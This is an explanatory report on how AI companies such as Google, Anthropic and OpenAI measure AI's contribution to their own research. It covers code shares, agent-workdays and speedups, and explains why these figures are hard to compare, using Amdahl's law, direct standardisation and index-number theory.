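# Comparing AI companies' figures on how much AI speeds up their own research

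## What AI companies publish about AI speeding up their own research

AI companies use their own AI systems to help build the next ones, and since 2024 several have published figures on how much the AI contributes. Google gives the percentage of its new code that AI generates. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the share of its code that AI writes, how many times more code each engineer produces, its staff's estimate of their own output, and the share of its research that Claude "leads". OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, compares the hours its AI agents run with the hours its researchers work. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing what breaks.) Here, "acceleration figure" means any number that someone publishes as evidence of how much AI adds to, or speeds up, a developer's own research.

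Anthropic and OpenAI both say that the public needs such figures to follow progress towards recursive self-improvement, but they use the term somewhat differently. *When AI builds itself*, an essay Anthropic published in June 2026, uses it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and Anthropic writes that "we are not there yet". *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, a report OpenAI published in November 2026, uses it for the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. That is already happening, judging by the impression OpenAI reports among its own staff.

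### What AI R&D consists of

AI R&D is the work of developing and improving AI systems, including research on safety and security as well as research that makes models more capable. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe four kinds of activity: generating and choosing research ideas; designing experiments, which includes writing code and collecting data; running the experiments, sometimes across many machines that need watching; and analysing the results. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, divides the work into individual tasks. It is modelled on O\*NET, a catalogue economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. OpenAI sorts its agents' work by the six phases in Epoch AI's list: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running training and evaluations, analysing, and communicating.

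Writing code is only one part of AI R&D, and not all of a company's code is for AI R&D. Google's percentage covers all new code at Google, including code for products unrelated to training models. Agents also do far more of some parts of AI R&D than of others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, published on 6 September, found that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of the text the company's agents produced.

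### Four quantities that the figures mix up

In an invented example, a researcher wants to know whether a change to a training recipe makes a model better. Without AI, the experiment takes her 24 hours: 2 choosing and designing it, 8 writing the code, 10 waiting for the run to finish and 4 analysing the result. With AI, she has four agents write the code at the same time. Each runs for 2 hours, and she keeps one version and discards the other three. The other steps take as long as before, so the experiment takes 18 hours.

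AI wrote practically all of the code, so a code share (the percentage of code that a company attributes to AI) would be near 100%. But coding took only 8 of the original 24 hours, so AI's share of the whole job was a third.

The four agents ran for a total of eight hours. OpenAI counts eight hours of running time by one agent as an agent-workday, so she used one agent-workday of AI labour. Three quarters of that time produced nothing she kept.

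How much faster did she finish? A speedup is the time a piece of work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. For the coding it is 8/2, or 4. For the experiment it is 24/18, or about 1.3. The general rule, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law, is that if AI makes a fraction *f* of the original time *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

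If coding takes up a third of a researcher's time, Amdahl's law implies that even instantaneous coding would make her only 1.5 times as fast overall. Anthropic cites the same law about its own work, saying that human code review has become a new bottleneck since its staff began pushing more code around the organisation.

The example doesn't show how much faster AI itself progressed. The change to the recipe may not work. If it does, its value depends on how good the idea was, and the company's overall pace depends on how many such experiments its computers can run. OpenAI made this point in its September report, where it expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measurements of agents, code and experiments.

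Share of work, labour supplied, speedup and progress can therefore change independently, and one can be large while another is small. Chan and colleagues say that no single metric perfectly tracks the automation of AI R&D or its effects, and they propose using more than a dozen together.

### The headline figures

Google's series is the oldest. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives the share as 25% in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Singh's *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says* quotes Pichai, the chief executive, describing the 75% as "AI-generated and approved by engineers". Pichai also said that agents and engineers together had completed a complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have done a year before. That figure covers one job, which the company picked. By October,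 according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question*, he no longer considered the percentage meaningful, because AI is involved in nearly every line. He said instead that in the four weeks since Google had introduced Argon, a new internal tool, engineers had submitted 30% more code changes and reversed about a third fewer.

Anthropic's June essay gives three of the company's figures: the share of merged code that Claude wrote, the code merged per engineer, and an estimate from a staff poll. It also reports a 76% success rate for Claude's coding sessions on the most open-ended problems. Anthropic qualifies the larger multiples. It calls the roughly eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, and it expects that the real uplift was somewhat lower than the staff's fourfold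 estimate. The essay also gives two baselines for the eightfold rise: 2021–2025 in the opening and 2024 in the body. These aren't equivalent, because code per engineer had already begun to rise in 2025.

In September, Anthropic published the share of its AI R&D that Claude "leads": 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. This is AL4 on Epoch AI's scale of automation levels, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Claude models did the rating, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports on another Anthropic study, which found that the hours worked by the company's agents passed those of its human staff in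 March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees directing them.

OpenAI's September report gives the ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each workday of human labour. According to its November report, which has the newest company figures, agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la …* (2026) adds that researchers now run 5.7 agent-workdays each per calendar day. The Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) highlights the only figure that concerns progress, a gain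 by frontier models of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which places models on one scale by their benchmark results.

| Figure | What is counted | Period | Who measured | Quantity it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: 25%, 50%, 75% | New code across the company that AI generated | October 2024; autumn 2025; April 2026 | Google, as The Decoder reports | Share of work |
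| Google: 30% more | Code changes that engineers submit | Four weeks after the launch of Argon, autumn 2026 | Google, as Mint reports | Output, a stand-in for speedup |
| Anthropic: over 80% | Lines merged to production that the company can attribute to Claude | May 2026 | Anthropic | Share of work |
| Anthropic: about 8x | Lines merged per engineer per day | Second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | Anthropic | Output, a stand-in for speedup |
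| Anthropic: about 4x (median) | Own output with the model Mythos Preview against no AI at all | March 2026 | 130 research staff, each estimating, as Anthropic reports | Speedup |
| Anthropic: 76% | Coding sessions on open-ended problems that succeed without correction | May 2026 | A Claude model as judge, as Anthropic reports | Share of work |
| Anthropic: 26% | AI R&D work that Claude "leads" | August 2026 (February: under 1%) | Claude models, as 凤凰网 reports | Share of work |
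| Anthropic: 6x | Hours of interactive agents against hours of the people directing them | August 2026 | Anthropic, as Business Today reports | Labour supplied |
| OpenAI: 3.1 | Agent-workdays per workday of human labour, whole research organisation | Mid-August 2026 | OpenAI | Labour supplied |
| OpenAI: 5.7 | Agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day | October 2026 | OpenAI, as Infobae reports | Labour supplied |
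| OpenAI: 46% | Tasks of two to four human hours that agents complete on their own | October 2026 (March: 23%) | OpenAI | Share of work |
| OpenAI: 16.4 points a year | Gain of frontier models on a capabilities index | Since August 2025 | OpenAI, as iXBT reports | Progress of AI |

Each of these figures comes from the company it describes. In April 2026, Meta had only a target, to reach levels like Google's by the middle of the year, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The table has no rows for xAI or the Chinese developers and doesn't list Google DeepMind separately from the rest of Google, but that doesn't prove they publish nothing.

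### Why the table invites a ranking

Anthropic seems to rank first in this table. Its code share is 80%, compared with 75% at Google. Its agents work six hours for every human hour, compared with 3.1 at OpenAI in the same month. Claude succeeds at 76% of open-ended problems, while OpenAI's agents succeed at 46% of tasks that take a person at most half a day. Agent hours passed human hours in March at Anthropic but not until June at OpenAI. The figures seem comparable because the units look alike, the dates are close, and the companies compete for the same customers and staff.

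None of these comparisons is valid. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put Claude's share of the company's code at 90% or more, but they count scripts and experimental code that the more careful figure leaves out. The two ways of counting differ by up to ten points, twice the gap between Anthropic and Google. A company's figure may also include code written by another company's AI. The Decoder, for instance, relays a report that Google DeepMind allows some of its staff to use Anthropic's coding agent.

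The companies' figures for agent hours also differ in what they count. OpenAI divides the running time of agents across its research organisation by all the human labour there, and it counts people who manage projects or build infrastructure as researchers. Anthropic's sixfold ratio compares the hours of interactive agents with the hours of only the people who direct them, in a study that also covers lawyers and salespeople. The same study found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If the sixfold count includes that waiting, the agents were active for about 1.2 hours per human hour. OpenAI's two ratios cannot be read as a trend, since one is per workday of labour and the other is per researcher per calendar day.

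Anthropic reports success rates by how open-ended the tasks are, and OpenAI reports them by how long the tasks would take a person, so the two companies' percentages can't be compared directly. OpenAI also warns that part of the rise in its success rates since March may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over to AI.

Comparing figures from a single company can also mislead. Anthropic's "over 80%" for May is a share of lines of code, while its 26% for August is the share of all research work that reaches a demanding level of autonomy. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that Claude's role shrank. More than 90% of the work reaches at least the level below, AL3, at which Claude does large chunks under close human direction.

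Journalists also mix up these quantities. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described 3.1 agent-workdays as "more than three days of research output" for every day that human researchers work. OpenAI had described the figure as effort, meaning running time. An agent that runs all night on a failed idea adds to the effort but may add nothing to the output. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the 26% the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. It may well be a sign of that, but a share of work doesn't measure time.

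OpenAI's own figures show how far labour and progress can diverge. Agent running time per researcher rose elevenfold between May and October 2026, while the rate of 16.4 index points a year is about a sixth higher than the 14 that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. Most of the months behind the 16.4 came before the surge in agent use, and the two rates rest on different versions of the index, so the comparison does not show that the agents achieved little. OpenAI's available computing power also grew significantly after 2025 began, which would have sped up progress with or without the agents, so the difference between the rates does not measure AI's contribution either.

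## What makes two figures comparable

Two figures are comparable for a given purpose when they measure the same quantity, over the same scope of work, by methods with similar errors, in populations whose differences the reader knows. Hackl (2011), in *Comparability of Statistics*, cites a formal account in which every comparison involves a person, a situation and a purpose as well as the things being compared. The purpose matters because a crude figure is enough for someone who only wants to know whether AI does more at OpenAI than it did in the spring, but not for someone who wants to know which company is ahead.

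Two figures are comparable only if they measure the same quantity, and researchers' productivity is a different quantity from the pace of a company's research as a whole. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about 2.8 times as productive. The estimate applies a simple economic model to Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. Anthropic had written in April that AI fell well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. The two claims can both be true, because Kwa calculates that, after allowing for computing power, the 2.8 for researchers becomes about 1.8 for the company's research as a whole.

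Time saved is also ambiguous if the quality of the work changes. Two companies that both report a twofold speedup haven't gained equally if one now ships more bugs. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites an experiment in which consultants using AI finished a task faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right. It therefore pairs time saved with a count of the extra errors left in the finished work.

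Scope is hard to define precisely. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a threefold acceleration of research labour as AI being as useful to a company as having its employees work three times faster. A commenter objected that companies also use AI to generate training data and to grade answers during training, and that even employees working at double speed might not manage without AI for these tasks. The author replied that the measure covers only work that employees would otherwise do, and conceded that this made the definition less precise. Two companies could therefore reasonably differ on whether to count AI-generated training data as a contribution to research.

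Methods with large errors can still support some comparisons if the errors are alike, but the errors may differ between companies. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could disagree about what counts as a defect in AI-generated work, and that "human review" could mean a quick glance at one company and a detailed audit at another.

Two figures can be comparable even if the companies' researchers and the work they do are different, since anyone who knows the differences can try to adjust for them.

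### Trends, thresholds, rankings and ratios

Comparing two trends requires the least from the data. To show whether AI's part in research grew at both companies this year, each company only has to keep its own method and mix of tasks steady. It's fair to say that OpenAI's success rates and the share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic both rose during 2026, provided that OpenAI's researchers didn't just change which tasks they hand over. But we can't conclude that Anthropic's figure rose faster because it multiplied by more than 26 while OpenAI's, for the shorter tasks, only doubled. A share that starts near zero can multiply many times over without much more work shifting to AI.

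If the question is whether AI has doubled the speed of each company's researchers, each company's figure only needs to be accurate enough to show whether its speedup is at least 2x. A rough measurement can be enough for a company whose true speedup is 5x, but a company at 1.9x needs a very accurate method.

Ranking companies requires figures on the same scale, with errors smaller than the gap between the companies. Claiming a ratio, such as "AI speeds up company A's research twice as much as company B's", also requires the size of each figure to be right.

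To compare groups, survey researchers need a questionnaire to have measurement invariance, which means that it measures the same thing in the same way in each group. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of answers to the European Social Survey, distinguishes three levels. Configural invariance means that the same questions measure the idea in every group. Metric invariance means that a one-unit increase also has the same meaning in every group. Scalar invariance further requires the groups' intercepts to be equal, so that their scales start from the same point.

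A simple equation makes the difference easier to see. Suppose that staff at a company report

$$\text{reported speedup} = a + b \times \text{true speedup}$$

If two companies share the same *b*, their rises are comparable even if *a* differs. For example, if staff at one company report accurately and staff at the other habitually add 1, a true speedup that goes from 2 to 3 at both is reported as going from 2 to 3 at the first and from 3 to 4 at the second. The rises match, but a ranking would wrongly put the second company ahead. Rankings are reliable only if the companies share the same *a* as well, and ratios only if *a* is zero. If staff at both companies add 1, true speedups of 2 and 4 are reported as 3 and 5, which is the right order but a ratio of 1.7 instead of 2. The same error would turn a true speedup of 1.5 into a reported 2.5, putting a company past a threshold of 2 that it hasn't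 reached. So thresholds are easier to judge than rankings only when the companies are far from the threshold.

*Working Adults' Intentions to Participate in Microlearning* describes how comparisons between groups can fail when a norm within one group makes its members give systematically higher or lower ratings. This may have happened in METR's (2026) survey about how AI changes the value of people's work, in which METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other subgroup it studied. METR suspects that they had in mind earlier findings about the gap between perceived and actual productivity. In its early-2025 study, people had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. If METR is right, its staff would give lower answers than other people who benefit equally from AI. But its staff may also gain less from AI, and we can't tell which from the answers alone.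 An AI company whose staff build the product and hold shares in the company could plausibly have a norm that raises their answers.

### Equal gains, different work

Even perfect instruments would leave a problem, because companies divide their effort differently among kinds of work. The formula for the overall speedup extends Amdahl's law to any number of task types:

$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i / s_i}$$

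Here *wᵢ* is the share of researchers' time that task type *i* took before AI, and *sᵢ* is the speedup on it. With AI, task type *i* takes *wᵢ/sᵢ* of the old total time, so the sum of these terms is the new total time as a fraction of the old.

Suppose AI makes coding 5 times as fast and all other work 1.2 times as fast at two hypothetical firms. Before AI, researchers spent 70% of their time coding at firm A and 30% at firm B. The same work now takes 0.7/5 + 0.3/1.2 = 0.39 of the original time at A, so the overall speedup, S, is 2.56. At B it takes 0.3/5 + 0.7/1.2 = 0.64 of the original time, so S is 1.55. A's figure is 65% higher even though AI speeds up each type of work equally at both firms.

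If B's speedups were larger than A's on every kind of work, at 6x on coding and 1.3x on the rest, its overall speedup would rise to only 1.70, still far below A's.

A's 2.56 is still correct, since A's researchers would get through their old workload 2.56 times as fast. It needs no adjustment for A's heavy share of coding when used to estimate how much sooner A will finish its research, because that share affects how much time A saves. But the figure is misleading when used to judge at which company AI has become better at research.

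Outsiders usually don't know the task mix, and their guess about it strongly affects the gain they estimate. Kwa assumed that Anthropic's researchers spent half their time coding before AI, but said this was quite uncertain. In Kwa's simplest model, the gain is 8 raised to the power of the coding share. Kwa's share of 50% gives a gain of 2.8, while 30% would give 1.9 and 70% would give 4.3.

### Direct standardisation and the choice of weights

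Epidemiologists see reversals like the one between A and B in death rates. Robson, Purdie and colleagues (2007), in *Age standardisation*, report that between 1996 and 2000 Māori in New Zealand had higher death rates than non-Māori in every age group. Among people aged 65 and over, for instance, the annual rate was 6,424 per 100,000 for Māori and 4,649 for non-Māori. But the crude rate for all ages together was lower for Māori, at 490 against 762, because the Māori population was much younger.

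The usual remedy is direct standardisation. Statisticians keep each group's rate for each age but combine the rates using the age structure of one standard population. *Age Standardization in Health Statistics* (Katanoda, Bray and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to 1844. For AI companies, this means keeping each company's speedups *sᵢ* and replacing its time shares *wᵢ* with common ones. With half the weight on coding and half on the rest, firm A and the original firm B both come out at 1.94, as they should. The improved B comes out at 2.14, ahead of A.

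Choosing the common weights is harder, as adding a firm C shows. C gains 8x on coding but only 1.1x on everything else.

| Common weights (coding / rest) | A (5x, 1.2x) | Improved B (6x, 1.3x) | C (8x, 1.1x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 2.56 | 2.88 | 2.78 |
| 50 / 50 | 1.94 | 2.14 | 1.93 |
| 30 / 70 | 1.55 | 1.70 | 1.48 |

B ranks above A under any weights because it gains more on both kinds of work. C ranks above A if coding gets most of the weight and below A if coding gets little, and the two are practically tied at equal weights. No fact about the firms determines which weights are correct.

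The choice of standard also changes results in real populations. Robson and colleagues found that Māori death rates were 2.24 times those of non-Māori with the Māori population as the standard, 2.10 times with an older world standard and 2.02 times with the World Health Organization's newer one. The newer standard gives more weight to old age, where the two groups differ least. The ranking of causes of death changed too, with external causes, such as accidents, third for Māori under the Māori standard and fifth under the other two. Robson and colleagues conclude that the choice of standard has political implications. For AI companies it would have commercial ones, since each would prefer weights that favour the work AI speeds up most for it. Weights from outside the companies, perhaps built on Epoch AI's task list, would at least prevent them from choosing weights in their own favour.

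Statistics about AI can be just as sensitive. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, tried weighting a subset of 56 models by how many tokens (the chunks of text that models process) customers bought from each. This made the measured yearly fall in prices more than 50% steeper.

Trends depend less on the choice of standard. *Time to update the Japanese standard population for comparing mortality rates* explains that the standard hardly affects changes over time when the rates for different ages move together, but matters when they diverge. Speedups on different AI R&D tasks probably diverge, because agents have taken over coding much faster than deciding what to study. If the speedup on coding doubled from 5 to 10 at both A and the original B, and nothing else changed, A's overall figure would rise by 22% and B's by 5%. Both trends would be accurate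 against their own baselines, but a reader might conclude that AI had improved much more at A.

Standardisation also makes the result harder to interpret, because the 1.94 describes an imaginary firm that splits its time evenly rather than A or B. It requires time shares and speedups for every category, with all companies using the same categories, and companies don't normally publish this data. Chan and colleagues propose that companies collect the time shares with tracking software that uses an AI system to classify the activity on a researcher's screen. They note that this raises privacy concerns and would miss time spent thinking away from the computer.

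Any standard also goes out of date. The International Agency for Research on Cancer still uses a world population that dates from 1960. According to Katanoda and colleagues, the agency decided in 2002 that switching to a newer standard would bring more confusion and delay than benefit, since both gave similar estimates of relative risk. Japan has moved from a 1935 standard to a 1985 one and then to a 2015 one, and its National Cancer Center publishes cancer mortality under the latest two so that readers can follow the series across the change. A standard mix of work for AI companies could go out of date sooner, because populations take decades to age while a company's mix of work can change in months, partly because of AI.

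### When AI changes the mix

Suppose firm A's researchers do the same work as before. Coding used to take 70% of their time. With AI, the work takes 0.39 times as long as it did, and coding accounts for 0.14 of that 0.39, or 36%. If A measured its time shares today and put them into the formula above, it would get 1.65 instead of the true 2.56. Today's shares need a different formula, Σ*w′ᵢsᵢ*, where *w′ᵢ* is the share of time after AI, which gives 2.56. If a company published a speedup without saying when it measured the time shares, readers couldn't tell whether it had used the right formula.

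People shift towards the tasks that AI has made faster, so their mix of work changes. Economists have studied a similar problem with shoppers for about a century, using index numbers to measure how the cost of living changes when people respond to new prices by buying different things. An index based on the old basket of goods misses the benefit of switching, and one based on the new basket overstates what people would have lost at the old prices. METR (2026) applies this to AI by treating the time a task takes as its price. It distinguishes the speedup on old tasks, the speedup on new tasks and the gain in value, and finds that the gain in value lies between the two speedups.

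METR gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes. Each document or code change takes her an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change. If she still divides her day evenly, she now produces four documents and eight code changes. Her old day's output would take six hours with AI, a gain of 33%. Her new day's output would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50%. In a more extreme version, AI makes code changes five times as fast, and the gains are 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones. If value is the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes, the gain in value is 124%. A company could truthfully publish either 67% or 200% as the time AI saves.

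Cunningham (2026) derives the general bounds:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i / s_i} \;\leq\; \text{gain in value} \;\leq\; \sum_i w'_i s_i$$

The speedup formula is the lower bound, so it understates the gain in value when its inputs are accurate. This result assumes that doubling the time on every task would double output and that people divide their time to get the most value. METR cautions that the formula could even overstate the gain if people misjudge where AI helps them.

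If firm A and the original firm B keep their old time shares after AI arrives, A's gain is between 2.56 and 3.86, and B's is between 1.55 and 2.34. A's gain is therefore larger, and A has passed a threshold of 2, but B may not have. A's gain could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.5 times B's. This uncertainty remains even with perfect knowledge of the time shares and speedups at both firms.

To narrow the range, we need to know how easily one kind of work can replace another, which economists measure as an elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0, research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and the speedup formula is exact. At 1, people divide their time the same way whatever AI speeds up, and above 1 they shift time towards the work it speeds up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects values of 0.5, 0.61 and 0.67 from models of AI-driven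 growth, though these draw on estimates for capital and labour across the economy, not on AI research. At 0.5, firm A would gain 2.90 and B 1.67. Cunningham guesses in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026) that language models mostly speed up work that substitutes for other work, which would make the elasticity higher.

Kwa argues against very low elasticities. With an elasticity of 0 and half of all time spent on coding, even instantaneous coding could only double the amount of code, because the other work would take up all the time. Anthropic reports an eightfold rise. Kwa infers that the elasticity is at least about 0.5, since anything lower would require an implausibly large speedup on coding. This is a good argument if the new code is like the old code, but it weakens if much of the new code is padding or does things that hardly matter, because useful output then rose less than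 eightfold.

### Work that nobody would have done without AI

Cunningham compares the problem to a machine that turns lead into gold and makes gold 99% cheaper. Judged by what people bought before, the machine is nearly worthless, because they spent almost nothing on gold. Now suppose they start making ordinary things out of gold and spend 1% of their income on it. At the old price, that gold would have cost their whole income, so the machine seems to have doubled what they can afford. Both calculations are correct, but neither is a sensible estimate of the benefit.

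METR calls work of this kind a "Cadillac task", meaning something that people do only because it takes so little effort with AI. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the example of one of its authors, who began building personal apps once a Claude model could produce a working one in a single attempt, cutting months of effort to minutes. But he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him. *Formal Uplift* shows that for such tasks the speedup on new work can exceed the gain in value by any factor.

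Using the same task weights for every company doesn't solve the problem of work that researchers didn't do before AI. Weights based on the time before AI give this work a weight of zero, and weights based on current work hugely inflate the speedup. A company founded after coding assistants became common also has no period before AI to take weights from. Chan and colleagues point out that survey respondents may stop mentioning a task that AI has fully taken over, because they no longer consider it part of their job, and that questions about familiar tasks won't pick up new ones such as reading through AI logs.

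Controlled studies have this problem too. In METR's (2026) study of how much time AI saves, some developers said they now attempted different kinds of tasks, ones that suit AI agents. METR concluded that the time differences it measured may not reflect differences in value. When Anthropic asked its research staff to compare their output with Claude Mythos Preview to their output without AI, a researcher who pictured her current projects would probably have given a higher number than a colleague who pictured his 2021 work. Another company could ask the same question word for word and still get answers about a different mix of tasks.

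## The share of code written by AI

Companies' figures for the share of code written by AI are harder to compare than they look. Each is a simple percentage, but the published rules differ on which code counts as written by AI and which code belongs in the total.

### What the companies count

*AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) gives an exact definition of the share of code written by Google's autocomplete tool, which suggests code while an engineer types. The share is the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions, divided by the sum of those characters and the ones they typed by hand. It excludes pasted text and came to 50%.

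Four months later, according to TechRadar's *Alphabet CEO says more than a quarter of new code at Google*, Pichai gave a much lower figure, saying that AI generated "more than a quarter" of all new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. AI's share is unlikely to have halved while Google was adding AI features, so the two figures were probably calculated differently. They may be shares of different totals. If half of Google's new code was pasted or automatically generated, 50% of the rest would be 25% of the whole.

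Google's later figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. Pichai described the 75% as "AI-generated and approved by engineers", which leaves unclear whether Google counts characters, lines or whole changes, and whether a line that an engineer rewrites before approving it counts as AI-generated. The 2024 rule relies on engineers accepting suggestions as they type, so it can't simply be applied now that agents write whole changes.

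Anthropic's counting rule is clearer. Its figure of over 80% is the share of lines merged to production (added to the shared codebase) that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company says its attribution system has gaps, and that the lines not credited to Claude include automatically generated code that no person wrote either. Both lower the figure.

The same essay also mentions the leaders' broader estimate of 90% or more, and news outlets reported both numbers. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* puts the leaders' estimate in its headline but explains both figures in the article, while The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* leads with the narrower one. There was similar confusion earlier, when the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, said in January that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, but a spokesperson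 put the figure at 70% to 90% (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*).

The choice of counting rule once made a much bigger difference at Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimated in October 2025 that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines, but probably closer to 90% of all useful code, including scripts that run only once. These are an outsider's estimates, based partly on conversations with Anthropic staff. If they are roughly right, AI's share of merged lines rose by about 30 percentage points between October 2025 and May 2026, while its share of all useful code hardly changed.

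Less information is available about other companies. Nolan reports that Microsoft's chief executive put the AI share at about 30% in April 2025, but she doesn't explain how this share was counted. For OpenAI, she cites only a post by one pseudonymous researcher, who says he no longer writes any code himself. Meta's target is to reach Google's level, so any ambiguity in Google's counting rule also applies to Meta's target.

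### One week of code under several rules

Suppose that in one week an agent writes 1,100 lines of code, of which a company merges 800 and discards 300. People type 200 lines, all of which the company merges. Conventional programs without AI generate another 500 merged lines, for example to connect two systems. The 1,000 merged lines from the agent and the people arrive in ten changes. The agent wrote at least part of nine of these changes and all of six.

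| What the company counts | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged lines that the agent or a person wrote | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
| The same, plus discarded lines | 1,100 / 1,300 | 85% |
| All merged lines, including automatically generated ones | 800 / 1,500 | 53% |
| Changes that contain any AI code | 9 / 10 | 90% |
| Changes that AI wrote entirely | 6 / 10 | 60% |

All five percentages are accurate. Anthropic's rule resembles the one that gives 53%, because its total includes automatically generated lines. If such lines made up 10% of a company's merged code, an AI share of 80% under Anthropic's rule would rise to 89% when counting only lines that an agent or a person wrote. Nobody outside Google can tell whether its 75% needs the same correction.

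Gaps in attribution also affect the share. If the company's tracking missed 100 of the agent's 800 merged lines, the 80% in the first row would fall to 70%. A company could therefore raise its reported share by improving its tracking, with no change in who writes the code.

### Which code goes into the count

Even under the same rule, two companies could report different shares because their codebases differ. AI may help less with old code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose oldest code dates from 2012. When developers there started using AI, their output rose by 44% in repositories (separate stores of code) created since 2022. In older repositories it rose by 12%, too little to distinguish from no effect. The newer repositories also use more modern programming tools, so age may not be the cause.

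If AI's share of the code follows the same pattern, Google would tend to report a lower share than Anthropic even if their AI were equally good, because Google has maintained some of its products for decades and Anthropic was only founded in 2021.

Much research code never becomes part of a product. A researcher may write a script to train a small model, read the result and never use the script again. A count of merged lines misses that script unless the company also merges its experiments. Redwood Research's two estimates suggest that AI writes a larger share of this throwaway code than of merged code. So a company that keeps its experiments in the shared codebase could report a higher AI share than one that leaves them in researchers' own folders.

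Anthropic's headline figure leaves out the experimental code where much of the research happens, so, like Google's company-wide figure, it doesn't isolate AI R&D.

### From lines of code to results

Anthropic's other code figure, the eightfold rise in merged lines per engineer, measures the volume of code. The daily number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as Claude worked on its own for longer. Anthropic warns that the rise overstates the gain in productivity because lines measure quantity rather than quality. It also says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write. That removes one motive for padding, but an agent may still write more lines than a person would for the same job.

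If Claude wrote 80% of eight times as much code, as Anthropic's two figures suggest, the other 20% comes to 1.6 times as many lines per engineer as in 2024, when Claude wrote very little. Engineers are probably not typing 60% more than they used to, and one told the company that they had not written any code for about five months. Some of the remainder is therefore likely to be automatically generated code, or code by Claude that the attribution system missed. If "over 80%" means about 88% or more, there is no increase to explain.

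Google also has an eightfold figure. Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that a team working on Chrome was on track to finish two years' work in three months. That is a forecast of the delivery time for one project, so it is not comparable to Anthropic's eightfold figure.

Redwood Research guessed that engineers become less than twice as productive when AI writes 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value. A commenter replied that engineers at good companies remain responsible for the quality of what they merge, and would have been surprised by a gain below fourfold. They disagree about how much an average merged line is worth once AI writes most of the code.

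A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes submitted for review) per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and the number submitted per active developer was 2.09 times as high as in early 2025. By the goal's measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes engineers who submitted none, the number was 2.31 times as high.

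Some of the increase may have had other causes. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and used coworkers' output in the same month to account for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI use is associated with a 1.46-fold increase in output, though they are more confident of its direction than of its size. This is closer to Redwood Research's guess than to the commenter's. The company they studied put no limit on spending on AI tools, so they regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. An AI company with stronger internal models might still see a larger increase.

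The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers do not seem to have responded to the public goal by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Google's wording suggests that it counts only AI code that engineers have approved. A company that counts this way could see its share of AI-written code fall as it automates review. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues say that their checks do not show what the added code is worth.

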